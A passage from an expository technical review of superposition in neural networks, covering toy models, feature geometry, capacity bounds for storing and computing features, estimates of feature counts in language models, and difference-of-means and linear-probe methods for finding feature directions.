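where |Wᵢ| is the length of Wᵢ. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out. It falls as the vectors approach length 1, and Elhage and colleagues call this reduction the feature benefit. The second sum is the cost of interference. In the two-feature case with equal importance, dropping a feature adds 1 to the first sum, while W = [1, −1] adds 2 to the second, because each feature interferes with the other. Making the features rarer shrinks both costs in the same proportion, so sparsity never tips the balance in favour of overlapping vectors.

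With the ReLU, when only feature i is active, at full strength, the interference term becomes the sum of Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)². A term in this sum is zero if the dot product is negative, or if it is positive but small enough for a negative bias to outweigh it, so neither kind of interference adds to the loss on these inputs. Interference can still add to the loss when two or more features are active, but as features become sparser, such inputs become rare much faster than inputs with one active feature.

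Using a negative bias to remove false readings also makes correct readings less accurate, as the pentagon shows. Suppose five vectors of length 1 point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and one feature is active with a value of 1. Its two neighbours, 72 degrees away on either side, each get a reading of 0.31. The other two get −0.81, which the ReLU changes to 0. A bias of −0.31 would remove the neighbours' false readings too, but it would also lower the correct reading from 1 to 0.69. Lengthening all the vectors to 1.20 and setting the bias to −0.45 brings the correct reading back to 1 and keeps the neighbours at 0, but a feature with a true value of 0.5 then gets a reading of only 0.28. Training produces a compromise, with a slightly negative bias and slightly longer vectors.

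Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. Computing one absolute value exactly takes two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative. With dense data, each neuron responded to a single feature. With sparse data, neurons responded to several features each, and the network approximated more absolute values than it had neurons to compute exactly. In one recurring pattern, a neuron that responded to two features produced a false positive signal for one of them. A second neuron pushed that signal below zero, and the final ReLU then set it to zero.

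### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of the space a feature has to itself, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² ÷ the sum of (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)² over all features j

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has D = 1, and a feature that the model ignores counts as 0. For two opposed vectors of length 1, D = 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = ½. In the pentagon, the dot products with the other four vectors are 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice, so D = 1 ÷ (1 + 0.19 + 1.31) = 2/5.

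Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. As the features became sparser, the number of dimensions per feature fell unevenly, staying near 1 at first and then near ½ over a wide range of sparsity. In that range, the features had formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. The dimensionalities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of features.

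| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions they share | Dimensionality of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposed pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

The 30-dimensional space thus divides into mutually orthogonal groups of a few features each. A feature interferes only with the others in its group, which makes it less likely that several false readings add up. Many of the shapes also solve the Thomson problem of arranging electrons on a sphere to minimise their energy. The two problems are similar because, once the number of features the ReLU model represents is fixed, reducing interference means spreading points over a sphere.

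### Abrupt changes

The best arrangement can change suddenly as the data change. In the two-feature case, again with zero biases, let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I. Dropping the second feature gives a loss of Ip/3, dropping the first gives p/3, and storing both in opposite directions gives (1 + I)p²/6. At p = 0.5, dropping the second feature is best if I is below 1/3, storing both is best if I is between 1/3 and 3, and dropping the first is best if I is above 3. As I passes 1/3, the best length for the second feature's vector jumps from 0 to 1. At p = 0.1, the range in which storing both is best widens to between about 0.05 and 19.

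Elhage and colleagues trained ten models at each combination of importance and sparsity and found a similar map, with three regions and fairly sharp borders. They call these borders phase changes, by analogy with ice melting. The pentagon also changes abruptly. As one of its five features becomes rarer, the other four gradually move into its space. Once the others are active about 2.5 times as often as the rare feature, the best solution switches to two pairs of opposite directions, and the rare feature is no longer represented.

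In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly (without biases) for every possible W, not only the three simple options. He found that some of the apparent jumps at the borders are smooth. He also found another arrangement for dense data in which both features are important. Both weights are about 0.71, so the two features point the same way and the model can't distinguish them.

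Elhage and colleagues thought superposition would probably occur in real networks, but they were much less sure about the geometry, some of which seemed to them "too elegant to be true". Later work supports this caution. Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and others used a quadratic toy model, which tended to put many features into one large overlapping group, whereas the ReLU model forms small shapes. Redwood Research repeated the original experiments and found that the phase diagram looked quite different with other activation functions.

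### How the loss shapes the result

The claim that linear models never use superposition also depends on the choice of loss. Superposition requires a non-linear step only because the toy model's loss covers all the features, and so penalises false readings on inactive ones. If only one feature were active on each input and the loss covered only that one, a linear model could arrange 100 unit vectors around a circle and achieve a loss of zero, because the dot product of each vector with itself is 1. The false readings on the other 99 features would be large, but they wouldn't count towards the loss.

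How much this weakens the original result depends on what later layers need. A neuron that responds to cats should be inactive when there is no cat, so in that case a loss that ignores inactive features makes the task unrealistically easy. The requirement is looser at the output of a language model, where the correct token needs a higher score than the others, but the other scores don't have to be zero.

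Shi and colleagues describe another case, in which Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 50 neurons to apply the ReLU function to each of 100 features. With squared error, the network handled half the features well and dropped the rest. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large mistakes more than many small ones, it spread its errors almost evenly across the features. Each feature then used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The data and network size were the same in both cases, so sparsity and a shortage of neurons don't guarantee superposition.

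### When interference helps

The regular shapes arise when features are independent, but many real features occur together. When Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on features that were always active at the same time, the models placed these features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't. With even less room, the models merged two features into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference was harmless.

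Prieto and colleagues argue that this picture still omits an important effect in real text, where interference can improve the reconstruction. For example, suppose that "Hong" and "Kong" always appear together, and a model has one dimension for both, with a weight of 0.71 (1/√2) for each word. When both are present, h = 1.41, and each word's reading is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. Half of that reading comes from the word itself and half from the other word. If the model filtered out the second half as noise, the reading would be 0.5 instead of 1.

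The same works for larger groups of features if their values vary together closely enough. If the values of d features vary along only m independent directions, so that their covariance matrix has rank m, a linear model with m dimensions can reconstruct all d features exactly, by the same method as PCA. When values are measured from their averages, feature i contributes |Wᵢ|² times its own value to its reading, and interference from the other features adds the remaining (1 − |Wᵢ|²) times that value. In the example, |Wᵢ|² is ½, so half of the reading comes from interference.

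The low-rank solution also needs much smaller weights. To filter out interference, a model needs a vector of length about 1 for every feature it represents, so its squared weights add up to about d. In the low-rank solution, they add up to m. With 10,000 features and 200 dimensions, the total is 200 instead of about 10,000. Weight decay, a common training technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, therefore favours the low-rank solution. A tight bottleneck, where m is much smaller than d, also favours it.

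The covariance of real text is only approximately low-rank, so some harmful interference remains. A ReLU with a negative bias can filter it out, and one model can use both mechanisms.

### The bag-of-words experiment

To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common words such as prepositions. They divided the text into chunks of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and turned each chunk into a bag of words, a list of 10,000 ones and zeros recording which words appeared in it, regardless of order or frequency. They then trained the same kind of ReLU model as in 2022 on about 1.6 million of these lists. The model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, here through a narrow middle layer. The features are the words, so the correct answers are known, but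 the correlations between words come from real text.

With 200 dimensions, the word vectors formed clusters by meaning, such as sports terms, verbs and names. With 800 dimensions the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay brought them back. Both results fit the argument. Words on the same subject tend to appear in the same chunks, so if their vectors have positive dot products, each word that is present raises the readings of others that are likely to be present too. Spreading the vectors as far apart as possible would lose this benefit.

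For example, the model could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input (R² near zero), but on real chunks of text the R² was above 0.5. The band members' surnames showed the same pattern. In 81% of the test chunks that contained "Beatles", the surrounding words improved the reconstruction. When those words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU prevented a false positive. Similarly, the vector for "Christmas" is aligned with the one for "December", so a mention of the month raises the model's output for the holiday, while the contributions of all twelve months together almost cancel.

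Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a decoder without a ReLU can recover the feature. The names of the months, whose vectors form a circle, can be recovered this way with an R² of 0.98, although none of the vectors is orthogonal to the rest. In a model with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while 4,073 others needed a non-linear decoder. Filtering is therefore still common in realistic data, and the 2026 result only qualifies the original account.

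The arrangement of correlated features depends on the number of dimensions available. In an artificial test with 12 features correlated in a cycle, the ReLU model arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions, put them in opposed pairs when it had six to ten, and made them all orthogonal when it had 12. The 2022 experiments on correlated features hadn't shown helpful interference because their correlations were too simple. Their pairs of features varied in too many independent ways for a few directions to capture most of the variation.

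A set of words is still far simpler than what a language model represents, and Prieto and colleagues can't yet predict exactly when each mechanism dominates. But their result explains why related features in language models often have similar directions, which the 2022 account didn't. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) likewise argues that features can be "meaningfully non-orthogonal". If so, making them orthogonal to avoid side effects when editing a model may distort the concepts. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, which arises from a lack of space, from structural interference, which reflects relationships the model must represent, such as the order of the days of the week.

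### Evidence from real language models

In a real model the features are unknown, so the evidence is less direct. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained linear probes, each limited to a few neurons, to detect over 100 features. In early layers they found neurons that each respond to many unrelated word combinations. Several of these neurons together represent "social security", for example, and identify the phrase much better than any one of them can alone. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's later search, in which hardly any two-word phrase had a neuron of its own.

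Toy models filter interference using large input weights and negative biases, and Gurnee and colleagues also looked for this pattern in the Pythia models. The weights suggest that the first quarter of the MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. In middle layers, some broader features, such as "this text is Python code", seem to have dedicated neurons, though Gurnee and colleagues caution that nobody can yet prove that a neuron responds to only one feature. This contrast roughly matches the toy model, in which common and important features get their own dimensions and rare ones share.

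Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail, provide another kind of evidence. If a feature's reading picks up a little interference from many other features, an attacker can change all of those features slightly at once, and the small errors add up. In the toy model, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Stevinson and others on small classifiers, in which all 1,000 attacks failed once the network had as many dimensions as classes. In larger image classifiers, the same group found that successful attacks followed the pattern of interference more closely as they narrowed the layer. These results support superposition as one cause of the vulnerability, but there may be other causes.

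### The link to scaling laws

Larger language models make better predictions, with the loss falling roughly as a power of the model's size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, propose that superposition helps explain this neural scaling law. They used a variant of the toy model in which some features are much more frequent than others. They reduced superposition with weight decay and increased it with the opposite, a push towards vectors of length 1.

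With weak superposition, the model represents the most frequent features and ignores the rest, so its loss depends on how often the ignored features occur. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. If the frequencies follow a different pattern, the loss may not follow a power law.

With strong superposition, the model represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. In m dimensions, the squares of a unit vector's m coordinates add up to 1, so its squared dot product, or squared overlap, with a randomly chosen direction is 1/m on average. With 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.03 and its square is 0.001. Doubling the number of dimensions halves the average squared overlap and therefore the loss. In the experiments, the loss fell roughly as 1/m for very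 different patterns of feature frequency. The exception was a very uneven pattern, in which rare features with large overlaps dominated the loss and the exponent of m in 1/m rose from about 1 to about 2(α − 1).

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with between about 100 million and 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and its unembedding vector as the representation vector. These models have more than 50,000 tokens but at most several thousand dimensions. The average squared overlap between the vectors fell roughly as 1/m, as predicted. The loss, excluding the part that no increase in size removes, fell as m to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a series of models from a 2022 scaling study, imply an exponent of 0.88. Token frequencies in text follow a power law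 with α close to 1, so under weak superposition the loss would be expected to fall much more slowly.

The match is impressive for such a simple theory, but the evidence is indirect. As Shi and colleagues point out, the measurements cover only the output matrix, and the features inside the network needn't be tokens. The overlaps are also weaker evidence than the exponent, because vectors pointing in random directions would have squared overlaps of 1/m too. Wider models usually have more layers, so Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate, and they expect depth to matter more in models above 70 billion parameters. A stronger test would change the amount of superposition in a language model of fixed size and check whether the loss changes as predicted.

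Liu and colleagues suggest that training methods that encourage superposition could let small models match larger ones, and that weight decay discourages superposition. But in Prieto and colleagues' bag-of-words experiment, weight decay led to more of the helpful, linear kind of superposition. The difference probably comes from the data. Liu and colleagues used independent features, so shrinking the weights meant losing features, whereas Prieto and colleagues used correlated words, so a model could keep many of them with short vectors. Liu and colleagues also count a feature as represented only if its vector is longer than ½. In text, this count could miss many features that a decoder can recover from context.

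## How many features a layer can hold

Without interference, a layer can store only as many features as it has dimensions, so a residual stream with 4,096 entries could store 4,096. Superposition raises that limit by an amount that depends mainly on how many features are active at once and how later layers read them.

### Almost orthogonal directions

The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in size. With 4,096 dimensions that is 1/64, or about 0.016, which corresponds to an angle of about 89.1 degrees.

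Garg and colleagues use a standard argument to show how many such directions fit. Suppose a coin flip sets each entry of each vector to 1/√d or −1/√d. The probability that a given pair has a dot product larger than μ in absolute value is at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). Since m vectors form about m²/2 pairs, the probability that at least one pair exceeds μ is at most m²e^(−dμ²/2). If this bound is below 1, there is at least one choice of vectors for which no pair exceeds μ.

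With 4,096 dimensions and μ = 0.1, the argument guarantees about 28,000 vectors. Allowing overlaps of up to 0.2 raises the number to about 6 × 10¹⁷. Doubling the dimensions to 8,192 while keeping μ = 0.1 squares the original number, giving about 780 million.

Choosing the vectors carefully can't reduce their overlap much below that of random vectors. By the Welch bound, any m unit vectors in d dimensions include a pair whose dot product has an absolute value of at least √((m − d)/(d(m − 1))). For a million vectors in 4,096 dimensions, this is 0.0156, about the typical overlap between random vectors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applies the same limit when the vectors used to read features, called probes, differ from the vectors that represent them. If each probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's vector, the average squared dot product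 between probes and other features' vectors is at least (m − d)/(d(m − 1)).

Random vectors came within 0.05% of this minimum in their tests, so a layer can be close to it without training having found an efficient arrangement. The 40 published weight matrices they examined, 24 of them from sparse autoencoders, were all 0.6% to 20% above it. The excess measures how unequally the features share the dimensions. Autoencoders trained the same way on a randomly initialised copy of a model came within 0.7% of the minimum, so the inequality seems to come from what the model has learned. That would fit the clusters of related words in Prieto and colleagues' experiment.

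### Noise from the other active features

Small overlaps matter because they add up. Suppose 50 other features are active with a strength of 1. Each adds about 0.016 to a reading, with a random sign, so the contributions partly cancel and their total typically has a size of about √50 × 0.016, or 0.11. With k other features active in a layer of d dimensions, this noise is about √(k/d).

If a neuron's threshold for detecting a feature is ½, noise with a typical size of 0.11 causes a false alarm only when it reaches 4.5 times that size, which has a probability of about 3 in a million. That rate is low for one feature, but a layer storing a million features would have about three false alarms per input.

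Avoiding these errors requires a layer wide enough to keep the largest noise value below ½. The largest of m random noise values is about √(2 ln m) times the typical one, or 5.3 times for a million features. With k active features in d dimensions, the typical value is √(k/d), so d must be above 8k ln m. For 50 active features out of a million, that is about 5,500 dimensions.

This calculation assumes that the active features are a random selection. If all 50 overlaps instead had the typical size and the same sign, they would add up to 0.78, and an absent feature would look present. If the active features were the 50 worst out of a million random ones, the reading would exceed 3.

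Ivanitskiy and colleagues analyse both cases for a decoder with a bias and a ReLU. When the active features are random, the decoder can, with high probability, correctly identify up to about d/log m of them. If it has to succeed for every possible combination, the number falls to about √d, even when the vectors are spread very evenly. For d = 4,096 dimensions and m = 1 million features, these expressions come to about 300 and 64, ignoring constant factors.

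Real text fits neither case exactly. Related features tend to occur together, so the active ones aren't a random selection. But almost all combinations of features never occur, so a language model doesn't need to handle every combination.

### The best any decoder can do

If the decoder can be of any kind, compressed sensing shows that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover the values of m features exactly when at most k are active. One decoder that achieves this picks, from all the lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation vector, the list with the smallest sum of absolute values. For example, suppose three features have representation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation vector is (0.6, 0.8). The third feature alone produces this vector with a value of 1, while the first two together produce it with values of 0.6 and 0.8,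 which sum to 1.4. The decoder therefore chooses the third feature.

The guarantee needs suitable representation vectors, such as random ones in enough dimensions.

Specifying which 50 of a million features are active takes about 780 bits. Shi and colleagues point out that the number of dimensions alone doesn't limit how many messages a vector can carry, because a single number with unlimited precision could encode everything. But if each entry lies between −1 and 1 and only steps of 0.1 can be distinguished, an entry carries about 4.4 bits, so the vector needs at least 179 entries to specify the 50 features.

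### The price of reading linearly

A network layer can't search through lists of feature values. Garg and colleagues therefore ask how many dimensions are necessary if a single dot product must read each feature. Every reading must be within a tolerance ε of the true value, for every combination of up to k active features with values between −1 and 1. They prove that

- a number of dimensions of order k² log m is enough
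- a number of order (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary.

The first proof uses the random vectors described above, with the same vector for writing and reading each feature. If every overlap is below ε/k, k active features can add at most k × ε/k = ε to any reading. Making all overlaps that small takes about (log m)/(ε/k)² = k²(log m)/ε² dimensions, which is where the k² comes from.

The second proof has to cover every possible choice of probe and representation vectors. It starts from an m-by-m table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of feature i's probe vector with feature j's representation vector. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. The table's rank, or number of linearly independent rows, is at most d because all the vectors have d entries. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere must have a high rank. So if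 d is too small, some entry off the diagonal must be large.

A contradiction requires more than one large entry, so Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to every group of about m/(4k) features. Each group must contain a pair in which one feature interferes with the other by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then implies that there are enough such pairs for some probe to pick up this much interference from each of at least 2k features. At least k of these contributions have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together.

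The table shows how the three expressions grow. It uses natural logarithms and leaves out the constants, so the numbers are not actual layer widths.

| Features (m) | Active at once (k) | Any decoder, enough: k log(m/k) | Linear, necessary: (k²/log k) log(m/k) | Linear, enough: k² log m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 10 | 160 | 700 | 1,800 |
| 100 million | 20 | 310 | 2,100 | 7,400 |
| 100 million | 100 | 1,400 | 30,000 | 180,000 |
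| 1 trillion | 10 | 250 | 1,100 | 2,800 |
| 1 trillion | 20 | 490 | 3,300 | 11,000 |
| 1 trillion | 100 | 2,300 | 50,000 | 280,000 |

Multiplying the number of features by 10,000 raises the linear requirements by only 50 to 70%, while multiplying the number of active features by ten raises them by a factor of 40 to 100. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features, though the number that can be active at once is much more limited.

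The constants can be large. With a tolerance of 0.25, the random construction needs about 4k² ln m ÷ 0.25² dimensions, which is about 118,000 for the first row of the table. It needs this many because it has to work for every combination of active features. The random-selection estimate, 8k ln m, gives only about 1,500 dimensions for the same ten active features.

The theorem limits only the overlap between one feature's probe vector and another's representation vector, so a sparse autoencoder may still detect its features well even if the vectors it uses to rebuild activations overlap strongly with each other.

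Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe doesn't help much. Garg and colleagues show that the lower bound still holds when features are either 0 or 1 and each probe only has to classify them correctly. A ReLU could still make superposition worthwhile in the toy models because they minimised the average error on sparse data, where harmful combinations of features are rare, while the theorem counts every combination.

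Borobia and colleagues used the published weight matrices to calculate how many features can be active before linear reading must fail in the worst case. In all 40 matrices, some feature becomes impossible to read reliably with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random arrangement of the same shape. They stress that this result applies to the worst feature and the worst input, so typical readings may still be good.

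### Computing with stored features

A network also has to compute new features from the stored ones. A simple test case is the AND of two features, which is 1 if both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Computing the AND of every pair of 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons if each pair had its own neuron.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which features share neurons instead. Each neuron reads a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two features in its subset are active. To compute the AND of A and B, the network averages the outputs of the neurons that read both. If there are five such neurons and A and B are active, all five fire and the average is 1. If A and C are active, only the neurons that also read C fire. If one of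 the five does, the average is 0.2 rather than 0. These errors become smaller with more neurons.

For a fixed number of active features, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m if each input feature has its own neuron, and roughly as √m if the inputs are in superposition too. Both growth rates apply when m is very large. Shi and colleagues note that for a million features, the factor in the first case, log⁸ m, is about 25 billion. Using one neuron per pair of features would take only 20 times that number.

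Errors can also grow from layer to layer. Hänni and colleagues add correction layers that push each reading back towards 0 or 1. With these layers, a deep network needs a width of roughly m^(2/3). They cite weak evidence that real models do something similar, which is that small changes to an activation vector in GPT-2 often have almost no effect on the output.

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves an upper limit on how many features a layer can compute. Suppose a network can be made to compute any list of ANDs, in any order, by changing only its weights. Different lists then require different weights. A list of 1,000 outputs has 1,000! possible orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits. A layer with n neurons and n inputs has n² weights, and if each holds a fixed number of bits, the layer can compute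 at most on the order of n²/log n features. For 4,096 neurons that is about 2 million, ignoring constant factors. Representing features has no comparable limit, since the number that n neurons can represent grows exponentially with n.

Adler and Shavit also construct networks that come close to the limit. These networks compute m′ ANDs exactly with about √m′ × log m′ neurons, by routing the two inputs of each AND to a shared set of neurons. The basic version allows only two active inputs, and the number of neurons needed grows exponentially as more are allowed.

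Hänni and colleagues can obtain all the pairs from fewer neurons than Adler and Shavit's limit allows because their list of outputs is fixed in advance, so the weights don't have to specify it. Shi and colleagues point out more generally that the limit applies to a network that must be able to learn any task in a family, and that a much smaller network may be enough for one particular task. How closely the limit constrains a language model depends on how arbitrary the connections between its features are.

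Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) later gave the constants in *The Ball and the Box*. They store features along random directions and compute every pairwise AND by adding the two features' readings. Without noise, the sum is 2 if both features are active, 1 if one is and 0 if neither is, so a natural threshold is 1.5. For a million features with 50 active, their formula gives a width of about 13,000 for all the outputs to be correct on almost every input. Raising the threshold to about 1.59 lowers this width to 9,300. The higher threshold helps because about 50 million pairs contain exactly one active feature and could cause a false alarm, while only 1,225 contain two and could be missed.

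Making the average number of errors vanish, with the threshold at 1.5, takes somewhat more dimensions, about 14,200. One inactive feature with an unusually high reading can cause errors in its pairs with many active features at once, so a few bad inputs can keep the average high. All these widths refer to the stored vector, and each of the 500 billion pairs still has its own output unit. Reading every pair correctly takes little more than twice the 5,500 dimensions needed to read the single features.

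It is less clear whether training finds such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe a network that Braun and others trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using 50 neurons. The network seemed to compute in superposition, because its error was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and dropped the rest. Bhagat and others then found that the set-up mixed a little of each feature into the targets for the others, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing. The later experiment with the fourth power of the error gives better evidence because it had no mixing. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activation pattern to another feature's neurons, the strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested.

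### Counting the features in real models

The number of features in a layer depends on what counts as a feature. Hänni and colleagues prove that even a wide layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of input features linearly readable. A probe can therefore find a huge number of features that training never produced and later layers never use. Most estimates instead come from sparse autoencoders, which learn only features that help reconstruct the activations.

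In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* of July 2024, Chris Olah reported that a sparse autoencoder had found 13 million features in a version of Claude, and argued that these were a small part of the total. They included features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections. If each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, the model should have at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion. Olah made a similar argument about people, noting that Claude could say who he was although the autoencoder had found no feature for him.

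The argument assumes that each place or person has its own feature. A model could instead represent a particular coffee shop by combining features for coffee shops, a street and a neighbourhood, so knowing a billion facts might not require a billion features. It is still plausible that a model could store that many. Going from 13 million features to 1.3 billion raises log m by only 28%, and if the extra features are rare, the number active at once hardly changes. A single layer with 4,096 neurons probably couldn't compute a billion arbitrary features, but a large model has many wider layers. Adler and Shavit suggest using the number of parameters as a guide to how many features a network computes.

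Later work hasn't produced a definite count. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained 256 sparse autoencoders on the layers and sublayers of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. That makes at least 8 million in total, but they can't all be counted as separate features, because what one layer writes to the residual stream usually remains there in the next. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also puts the number in the millions.

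Researchers choose the size of an autoencoder's dictionary before training, so the size doesn't measure how many features a layer holds. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, expect that dictionaries need to be very large to recover all the relevant features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves, under assumptions about the data, that a dictionary smaller than the true number of features approximately recovers some of them, and that larger dictionaries recover more, starting with the most common. If the dictionaries used so far are smaller than the true number, the existing counts would be underestimates.

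But a larger dictionary can also split one feature into several entries. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) compares this to measuring a coastline, where a finer ruler gives a longer measurement. The paper tested this on a network with 64 neurons and a simple task that limits how many meaningful features there can be. As the dictionary grew to 16 times the number of neurons, the feature count levelled off with a strong enough penalty on active entries but kept rising with a weak one. The absolute count depended on the settings, so the paper recommends comparing counts only between networks measured in the same way.

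Nobody knows where the count of features should level off for a language model. Olah suspects most features may be too rare for any current method to find. He compares them to dark matter, which astronomers know only from its effects.

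## Methods for finding feature directions

The cat and happy example began with known representation vectors, but in a trained network, researchers have only the activation vectors and must estimate the directions from them. They can use the difference of means, linear probes, sparse autoencoders or, since July 2026, the Jacobian lens. These methods need different data, and they don't all estimate the same vector.

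### Difference of means

The simplest method takes some texts that contain a concept and some that don't, runs the model on all of them, and records the activation vector at one layer, often at the last token. The estimate is

v = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation vector for texts with the concept and μ₋ the average for texts without it. If activation vectors are sums of representation vectors, as the linear representation hypothesis claims, then

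v = Δ₁a₁ + Δ₂a₂ + … + Δₘaₘ

where Δᵢ is the difference between feature i's average values in the two sets. If the sets differ only in the concept, every other Δ is zero and v is the concept's representation vector, however much it overlaps with others. So superposition alone doesn't bias this method.

Subtracting the mean activation of other texts from the mean activation of cat texts also picks up any other differences between the two sets. Suppose that 80% of the cat texts are happy but only 30% of the other texts are, and that each feature has a value of 1 when present and 0 when absent. If the cat vector is (1, 0) and the happy vector is (0.6, 0.8), the result is the cat vector plus half the happy vector, (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4). Adding this vector to make a text more about cats also makes it happier. Collecting more texts of the same kind doesn't help, because the gap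 of 50 percentage points remains.

The error can also be negative. If a third of the comparison texts are about dogs and none of the cat texts are, v includes the dog vector multiplied by −1/3. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025), which studies image networks, notes that concepts from one group, such as car and tree, may be negatively correlated because they exclude each other.

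Small imbalances between the two sets add up when a layer has many features. Suppose 1,000 other features, with nearly orthogonal vectors of length 1, each occur 2 percentage points more or less often in one set than in the other. Together they contribute a vector of length √1000 × 0.02, or about 0.63, compared with 1 for the concept itself.

The usual remedy is to use pairs of texts that differ only in the concept, such as "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible". *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) shows that if a method recovers concept vectors only up to a linear mixture, each estimated vector may change every concept, and that undoing the mixture requires pairs that differ in a single concept.

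Wrong labels do less damage if they are random. If a random 10% of the texts in each of two equally large sets belong in the other, the difference between the sets' averages is 80% as long as it would be with correct labels, but points the same way. *Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) finds that coordinated contamination, where the bad examples all show some other behaviour, also turns the vector towards that behaviour. Estimating the averages more robustly only partly corrects this.

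The method can also miss a concept entirely. In the simplified Othello example, black discs lay on one diagonal of a square centred on the origin and white discs on the other. If all four corners are equally common, both averages are (0, 0), so v is zero even though the two entries together determine the colour.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on labelled activation vectors. The usual kind, logistic regression, estimates the probability that the concept is present as

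p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Training adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps w short. The trained w is a probe vector. The difference of means can also serve as a rough probe, but overlap between features then affects its readings. With v = (1.3, 0.4), a text about an unhappy cat gets a reading of 1.3 and a happy text with no cat gets 1.1, so a little noise is enough to make them hard to tell apart.

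Linear discriminant analysis, an older type of probe, corrects for this:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors within each set, which describes how their entries vary, separately and together. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions that vary a lot for reasons other than the concept. In the example, only happiness varies within each set, so all the variation lies along (0.6, 0.8). If a little noise is added so that Σ has an inverse, w is almost exactly proportional to (1, −0.75), the correct probe vector for "cat". The probe removes the confound that remains in the difference of means, as long as the training texts include some unhappy texts with cats and some happy texts without them.

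A probe can cancel only the interference that occurs in its training data. If none of the training texts were happy, w would be proportional to (1, 0), and the probe would give a reading of 0.6 for a happy text without a cat. With more features than dimensions, exact probe vectors generally don't exist, so training finds an approximate one that fits the training texts.

A probe vector also doesn't show where a signal comes from. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) warns about this. In its simplest example, one sensor records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The best probe is (1, −1), which gives the two sensors weights of equal size although the second records none of the brain signal. In another example, the irrelevant sensor gets twice the weight of the relevant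 one.

Haufe and colleagues convert a probe vector into an estimate of the representation vector by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of all the data. For the cat probe, this gives a multiple of (1.3, 0.4), which is again confounded with happiness. Separating the two concepts requires converting both probes together and correcting for the correlation between cats and happiness.

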